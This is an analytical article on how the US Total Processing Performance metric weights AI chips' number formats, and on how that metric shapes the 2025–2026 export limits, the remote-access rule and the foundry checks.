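| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.5 | 89.9 |
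| MMLU-ProX (questions in many languages) | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| SciCode (complete scientific programming problems) | 15.1 | 14.1 |

Some real losses do not show up in the median. On a separate test of telling similar passages apart in a long text, three quantised versions scored 2.7 to 3.6 points below the original, well beyond what chance would produce. But for most tasks, an FP4 operation was almost as useful as a BF16 one, so v is close to 1 and the FP4 chip has nearly twice the FP8 chip's useful computing power whenever arithmetic is the limit.

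In a test that simulated long conversations with tools, NVFP4 produced 2.43 times as much output as BF16, although its peak arithmetic rate is four times as high. Part of that gain comes from reading shorter weights from memory.

A chip without FP4 arithmetic can also get the memory benefit. For the smaller Lightning model, Nvidia stored most of the weights in 4 bits and kept the activations that multiply them at 16 bits, which preserved a median of 99.24% of the accuracy. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods that Patel and Singh describe, also shorten only the weights, and models compressed this way don't benefit from a chip's FP4 rate.

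Kumar and colleagues found that quantising a model does more harm the more data it was trained on, and that the harm grows exponentially as the bit length falls. This was a reason to expect worse results, but Nvidia's extra round of training apparently repaired most of the harm to Super.

### Integers

TPP gives INT8 the same weight as FP8, and INT4 the same weight as FP4. Equal weighting is reasonable for 8-bit work. Castro and colleagues report that the JetFire method trained language models entirely in INT8 about 40% faster than in FP16, with accuracy close to FP16's. The main disadvantage of INT8 now is that some new chips run it slowly.

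At 4 bits, FP4 suits blocks of numbers with one outlier, while INT4 suits blocks of numbers of similar size. Suppose a chip scales a block so that its largest number becomes 6 in FP4 or 7 in INT4. A number one twelfth as large as the maximum becomes exactly 0.5 in FP4. In INT4 it becomes 0.58, which rounds to 1, an error of 71%. For a number five sixths as large as the maximum, the error is 3% in INT4 and 20% in FP4.

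*HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), a study of 4-bit training on Huawei's chips, cites a theory that integers can beat floating point, depending on the bit length and on how far the largest value in a block exceeds the typical one. Experimental results are mixed. Kumar and colleagues found that floating-point models had a slightly lower loss than their integer formula predicted, and the difference was clearer at 4 bits. But when Castro and colleagues tested an older training method in both formats, INT4 did far better than FP4. Neither format is better often enough to justify weighting them differently.

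### Binary and ternary models

The discount is largest for binary chips, which multiply one-bit inputs. At a TPP of 2,400, a binary chip can do 2,400 trillion operations per second, eight times as many as an FP8 chip with the same score. Linear weighting scores the binary chip too low if a binary operation is more than an eighth as useful as an FP8 one.

Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, trained models of up to 800 million parameters with weights and activations of one to eight bits. Training was stable even at one bit, but 4-bit integers gave the best accuracy for a given model size in memory and a given amount of computation to run the model. A binary model with four times as many parameters as a 4-bit model would take up the same memory but be less accurate. A binary operation was therefore worth less than a quarter of a 4-bit one, so TPP, which counts it as exactly a quarter,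 gives binary chips too much weight compared with 4-bit chips.

A binary chip also couldn't have trained these models by itself, because Panferov and colleagues ran the backward pass at 16 bits. Binary chips are therefore not much of a loophole currently, though nobody has published a comparable test on a very large model.

Using ternary weights, which are all −1, 0 or 1, usually doesn't lower a chip's TPP, because TPP uses the bit length of the longer input, which is usually the activation. Panferov and colleagues mention one ternary model, BitNet a4.8, that uses 4-bit and 8-bit activations. No change to how TPP weights bit length would close the possible loophole for ternary chips without multipliers.

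### The case for linear weighting

An official can check an exporter's TPP figure in a minute using only the chip's datasheet. The score doesn't change when someone publishes a better way to train in FP4. Most chips also score about the same in every format, and because the rule uses the highest result, a company can't lower its score by reporting a slow format.

There is also a theoretical argument for linear weighting. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) proposed measuring computers by information theory, the mathematics engineers use to rate communication links. In this framework, an operation can process no more information than its inputs contain or its output can hold. TPP also counts input bits, and Hawkins and Vuduc point out that it comes close to their measure.

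Their framework also supports giving formats of the same length the same weight. They calculate that the E5M2 version of FP8 wastes less than 1% of its capacity on redundant codes. But the maximum information an operation can process doesn't measure its value. An FP4 operation takes in half as many bits as an FP8 one even when both produce equally good answers, so information theory can't determine v.

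### Objections

Hawkins and Vuduc criticize the government's metrics, from Composite Theoretical Performance and Adjusted Peak Performance to TPP, as a series of changing correction factors without a principled foundation. One of their examples is the change from counting inputs and outputs in 2022 to counting only inputs in 2023. This is a fair criticism of how officials arrived at the formula, though Hawkins and Vuduc also consider the present version close to a principled one.

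Ning and Wentzlaff object to relying on theoretical peak rates alone, and changing the bit weights would not address that objection. In a review that is not about export rules, Patel and Singh argue that memory limits language models more than arithmetic does, which supports the objection.

Few critics have specifically objected to the weight TPP gives FP4. The Institute for Progress implied that FP4 counted for too much in training when it preferred 8-bit figures for comparing Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's FP4 training run of a 550-billion-parameter model has since weakened this argument.

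### Alternative measures

The three single-format chips show how other measures would change the ranking. The two flatter weights in the table use the bit length plus a constant, scaled so that an 8-bit operation still counts as 8.

| Measure | 16-bit chip | FP8 chip | FP4 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Unweighted count | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| Flatter weight, bits + 2 | 2,160 | 2,400 | 2,880 |
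| Flatter weight, bits + 32 | 1,440 | 2,400 | 4,320 |
| Floor of 8 bits | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 16-bit rate only | 150 | 0 | 0 |

An **unweighted count**, which counts every operation equally, is the simplest option and would catch the FP4 chip. It is accurate if short operations are as useful as long ones, which is nearly true of FP4 for running models. But a binary chip would score 2,400, four times as much as the FP4 chip, although binary operations are much less useful. Chips with a little-used 4-bit mode would also score twice as high as chips without one.

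Adding a constant to the bit length would make the weighting flatter. Adding 2 makes an FP4 operation worth 0.6 of an FP8 one, which matches Castro and colleagues' estimate for training. Adding 32, as Composite Theoretical Performance did, makes it worth 0.9. Either weight would catch the FP4 chip. However, someone would have to choose the constant, and the evidence supports different ones for training and for running models. A typical chip's formats would also no longer have equal scores. With the smaller constant, the B200's TPP would rise from 36,000 to 43,200 because its FP4 mode would score highest. Nvidia could then lower the chip's score by slowing only that mode.

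BIS could set a separate limit for each format, such as 150 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 300 at 8 and 400 at 4. The FP4 chip would exceed the 4-bit limit by half. As training methods improved, officials could adjust that limit without affecting other chips. But they would have to add a limit for every new bit length, and a 5-bit or 6-bit format might go uncontrolled until they did. Separate limits also wouldn't give officials a single number to add up across a shipment or a data centre.

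BIS could set a floor on bit length by counting any operation shorter than 8 bits as 8 bits long. This would need only one more sentence in the technical notes. The floor would double the FP4 chip's score and raise the binary chip's to 19,200. It would also double the scores of older chips with fast INT4 modes. The RTX 4070 Ti gaming card, for example, would go from about 2,570 to 5,140 and cross the 4,800 limit. A 6-bit floor would raise scores less, giving the FP4 chip 3,600.

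*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes metering computing power by rating every chip on its dense 16-bit peak performance. This makes ordinary chips easy to compare, but an export control based on it would, like Adjusted Peak Performance, give a score of zero to any chip that doesn't support the chosen format.

**Measured performance.** Officials could measure how long a chip takes to train a standard model to a given loss, or how fast it generates tokens at a given accuracy. Such a test would show that the FP4-only chip struggles with training but runs models well. Unlike the other measures, it would also account for memory and links.

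A score based on measured performance would depend on software as well as the chip. Castro and colleagues report that a straightforward version of their FP4 training method would have run slower than ordinary 16-bit training, while their optimised version was up to 2.6 times as fast. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia raised output by about 5% to 6% on the same chip by changing how the software stores the model's internal state. A manufacturer could submit a chip with poor software, obtain a low score and release better software after the export. Officials would also need a finished chip to test, but designers need to know the score before production begins.

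## TPP in licence limits, data-centre totals and foundry checks, 2025 to 2026

Officials can add up the TPP of individual chips to get an aggregate TPP for a shipment, a data centre or a country's imports. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. BIS restricts which chips a buyer can get, and since January 2025 it has also used aggregate TPP to limit how much computing power a buyer can get.

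### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the first limits of this kind in the last week of the Biden administration, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, while China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau could get nothing. Every other country, including India and Switzerland, received a quota.

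Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota by making certain commitments to the US government.

Small orders did not count towards the quota. Each company could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which Tom's Hardware gives as 1,700 H100s. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells on JD Supra, buyers had to tell BIS when they reached the yearly maximum, and any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more needed advance notification.

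| Diffusion Rule limit | Aggregate TPP | In H100s | In B300s (60,000 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country quota | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Company allowance per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 448 |
| Shipment that needs notification | 3.2 million | 202 | 53 |

A limit on the number of chips would have let buyers import far more computing power each time Nvidia released a faster product. A limit on the chips' combined TPP avoids this, but it works only if TPP fairly compares the computing power of old and new chips.

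None of these limits applied in practice. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the Commerce Department later called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some parts, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips.

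### The January 2026 limits for China

The policy that opened the Chinese market to H200-class chips sets two TPP limits, one per chip and one on the aggregate TPP of the exports. Each chip must have a TPP below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 GB/s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that fall within the limit. The MI325X performs 1,307 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit.

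| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 15,830 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 29,360 | 3,700 GB/s | No |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | about 30,000 | about 4,000 GB/s | No |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

Gaudi 3 fails the TPP limit because it is as fast at 16 bits as at 8, and TPP gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one. For a customer who works in FP8, Gaudi 3 is slightly slower than the H200 and has less memory bandwidth, yet its TPP is 85% higher. The score is accurate for customers who need 16-bit arithmetic.

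Under the cap, an exporter must show that the aggregate TPP of a product sent to China and Macau is no more than half the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to American customers since its launch. If every unit has the same score, TPP cancels out and the exporter may send one chip for every two shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 chips would have an aggregate TPP of about 7.9 billion, ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a country such as India.

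A chip made only for China can't qualify, because sales to China are capped at half of the chip's American sales, and it has none. The policy also covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

The independent laboratory that checks each shipment may test a sample of the chips. TPP is a theoretical peak, and any test program will run somewhat below it, so a measured speed can only establish a minimum for a chip's score. To confirm the stated TPP, the laboratory would also have to determine how many arithmetic units are active and how fast their clock can run. The exporter must declare the chip's power consumption at its maximum TPP and explain any change to its specifications since launch, which should make it harder to pass off a faster chip as a slower one.

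The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for its data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year.

US tariffs on semiconductors rose at the same time and used the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). TPP therefore now helps determine import tariffs as well as export licences.

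Nvidia doesn't appear to have published how many H200s it sold under the policy. By November 2026 it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China.

### The November 2026 limit on rented computing

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy B300s and rent them to a company in Beijing.

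The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts remote access. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. If it buys chips for other customers and later rents that much computing power to Chinese ones, the change of use also needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.

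Under the rule, a planned rental triggers the need for a licence to export or transfer the chips. Wiley's lawyers say BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without fully reversing it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of research by the analysis firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is close to its practical effect but less careful than the lawyers' wording.

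Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or cut off access. Earlier in the year, BIS had told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The licence requirement doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. This exemption depends on what the chips are used for, and TPP can't be used to tell whether it applies, because the same H100 can rank videos or train a language model.

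### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The limit equals about 758 H100s. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved on its H800s, that many H100s could train its V3 model in about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent, without a licence, enough computing power to train a model that was among the best of late 2024, though far less than leading companies use now.

The rule limits speed but not duration. A customer who rents 700 H100s for three years stays within the limit, while one who rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it, even though the first gets far more arithmetic done.

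Operators must add up the TPP of all the chips in linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies need a licence if they are linked, because their aggregate TPP is about 12.7 million, but not if they are separate. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without a licence.

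Spreading the chips across separate sites would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but would work well for running a finished model, since each site can answer its own users. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis similarly expects Chinese companies to move training to China and run models abroad.

It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". Ten unrelated customers renting 100 H100s each would be far below the limit if counted separately but above it, at 15.8 million TPP, if counted together. Adding them up better fits the rule's purpose of controlling what a data centre supplies to China. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding to be key subjects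 in the public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

Ten days before the rule took effect, Downing reported that Nvidia had set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, that would leave up to 4,900 for Chinese companies, more than six times what the rule allows without a licence.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that by early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals delayed or cancelled because of the rule. But the limit can't restrict chips already in China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, this amounts to around a million chips. If they were all H100s, their aggregate TPP would be about 17 billion, or 1,400 times the limit for a data centre.

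### How an unused number format shrinks the allowance

The B300 scores 60,000 in Nvidia's GB300 rack because of its fast 4-bit mode, so a data centre can rent at most 200 of them to Chinese companies without a licence. At its 8-bit score of 40,000, the limit would be 300. The 4-bit mode also lowers the limit by a third on the slower eight-chip board, from 333 to 222.

A customer who trains only in FP8 gets no benefit to offset having fewer chips. The table shows the total dense speed, in PFLOPS, of the most chips that fit within 12 million TPP.

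| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | Total at 16 bits | Total at FP8 | Total at FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,830 | 758 | 750 | 1,500 | – |
| Nvidia B200 (board) | 36,000 | 333 | 750 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (rack) | 60,000 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 60,400 | 198 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 340 | 1,490 | 2,980 |

Under the limit, a customer can rent 1,500 PFLOPS of FP8 compute with H100s or B200s, but only 1,000 with B300s. The MI355X's fast FP6 mode similarly reduces the number of chips a customer can rent, which would otherwise be nearly 300. For 16-bit work, a customer can rent less than half as much compute with Rubin chips as with H100s.

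The weighting has the opposite effect for a customer who uses FP4. The B200's 4-bit mode does not raise its score, so the limit still allows 333 B200s, which provide 3,000 PFLOPS at FP4. The 758 H100s allowed under the same limit have no such mode and can do the same work at only 1,500 PFLOPS. If FP4 is good enough for the task, as it often is for running a model, the limit allows B200 users twice the throughput.

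Renting out chips by the rack uses up the limit in larger steps. The 72 chips in a GB300 rack have a combined TPP of 4.32 million, so an operator can rent out two full racks but not three. If the chips were scored at 8 bits, the operator could rent out four. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has a TPP of about 10.1 million, which is most of the limit.

TPP is the hardware's theoretical maximum, so an operator probably can't recover the lost chips by promising never to run FP4. Nvidia could recover them by selling a B300 with its 4-bit mode permanently slowed by a third. That would lower the chip's TPP to 40,000 and let the same operator rent out 300 of them, without slowing FP8 work. An aggregate limit therefore gives chip designers a new reason to adjust the speed of one format.

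Aggregate TPP is also hard to interpret when a data centre mixes chips. An operator renting out 300 H100s and 120 rack-mounted B300s would have an aggregate TPP of 4.75 million + 7.2 million = 11.95 million, just within the limit. But the H100s are scored at 8 or 16 bits and the B300s at 4 bits, so the sum doesn't measure how fast the whole data centre could do any one job. If all the chips were scored at 8 bits, the total would be 9.55 million.

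Estimates of national computing power are just as sensitive to the number format. The Institute for Progress calculated in December 2025 that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would add 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China in 2026. The figure depends on whether Blackwell chips are counted at their FP8 or FP4 speed. Using TPP would give a ratio between the two.

### Why a foundry can't read TPP from a design

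Applying any of these limits requires knowing each chip's TPP, but foundries usually have to rely on what the designer tells them. In 2024, analysts found dies made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei was barred from using the foundry. TSMC had reportedly made them for another Chinese designer.

A designer sends the foundry a GDS file, which describes the billions of shapes to print across the chip's layers but doesn't label what the circuits do. To calculate TPP from this file, an engineer would have to work out which groups of transistors form multipliers, which number formats they accept and how many multiply-accumulates they finish per clock cycle.

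A foundry couldn't determine a chip's TPP from the design file alone. The file doesn't fix the clock speed, which the designer often settles after testing the finished chips. It also doesn't show how many processor blocks the designer will disable or how many dies will go in one package. The H100 and the H20, for example, use the same die but have TPPs of 15,830 and 2,368.

Transistors are much easier to count, because each one appears in the file as a recognisable crossing of shapes. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore used transistor counts in its January 2025 rule on the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make.

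### The 2025 presumption

Under that rule, a foundry must presume that a logic chip belongs in the upper class, 3A090.a, and is meant for data centres if it uses non-planar transistors or a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer. That covers a huge number of ordinary products, including phone processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave foundries and packaging companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

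- A designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as authorised, states the chip's TPP and performance density and shows that they are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed places, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the same.

Authorised designers had to be based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and let the foundry report information about them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). From April 2026 they would also have had to apply for approved status, but BIS postponed that date.

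For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher limit for 2028, probably by mistake.

The foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the greatest number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. At 130 million per square millimetre, a 250 mm² die comes out at 32.5 billion, which is over the limit. Real designs are less tightly packed. At the H100's average density of about 98 million, the same die would have 24.5 billion, which is under the limit. For such borderline cases, the foundry may instead use standard design software to count the transistors in the GDS file.

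Transistor count is a crude substitute for TPP and can put a chip in too high or too low a class. The H20 has 80 billion transistors, including disabled ones, so a foundry would have to presume that it was in the upper class, although it is in neither class. A chip with a third of the H100's circuits would have about 27 billion transistors and pass the count, even with high-bandwidth memory, but its TPP would be about 5,280, which is in the upper class.

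The rising limits will make the second kind of error more common. Nvidia's L4, which is in the upper class, has about 36 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. From 2029 a foundry could clear a similar design by counting its transistors, even though the chip would still legally need a licence.

### The November 2026 change and TSMC's pause

In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce the foundry rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rule in November. BIS says there are now fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a place that needs a licence for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster adds that the change affects designers without approved or authorised status, and that the location of a designer's ultimate parent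 company also matters.

The route through approved packaging companies had served as a fast track for chip designers in third countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times. BIS cut it back sharply to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced chips through shell companies in those countries. The report warns of damage to Samsung's foundry business and to Korean packaging companies.

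TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026), the new controls threatened chips for smartphones, televisions and cars because the rules extend to 16-nanometre and 14-nanometre processes, which are about a decade old. Designers now have to prove their chips comply.

A television chip might have 5 billion transistors and a TPP of 50, far too low for any AI control. Under the 2025 version, TSMC could have cleared the chip by packaging it and counting its transistors. If a Chinese designer can no longer use that route, the foundry may be unable to ship the chip without a licence, even though its actual specifications don't require one, because the foundry isn't allowed to rely on the designer's TPP figure.

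### Bills before Congress

Nanos and colleagues name two bills that could add to these controls, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) and MATCH. RASA would give BIS clear legal authority over remote access to controlled technology. The version the House passed in January 2026 contains no chip score of its own and would leave the thresholds to BIS. MATCH appears to be mainly about chipmaking equipment.

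An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act of 2025, would have made it US policy to refuse export licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the threshold BIS has used since 2023. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill.
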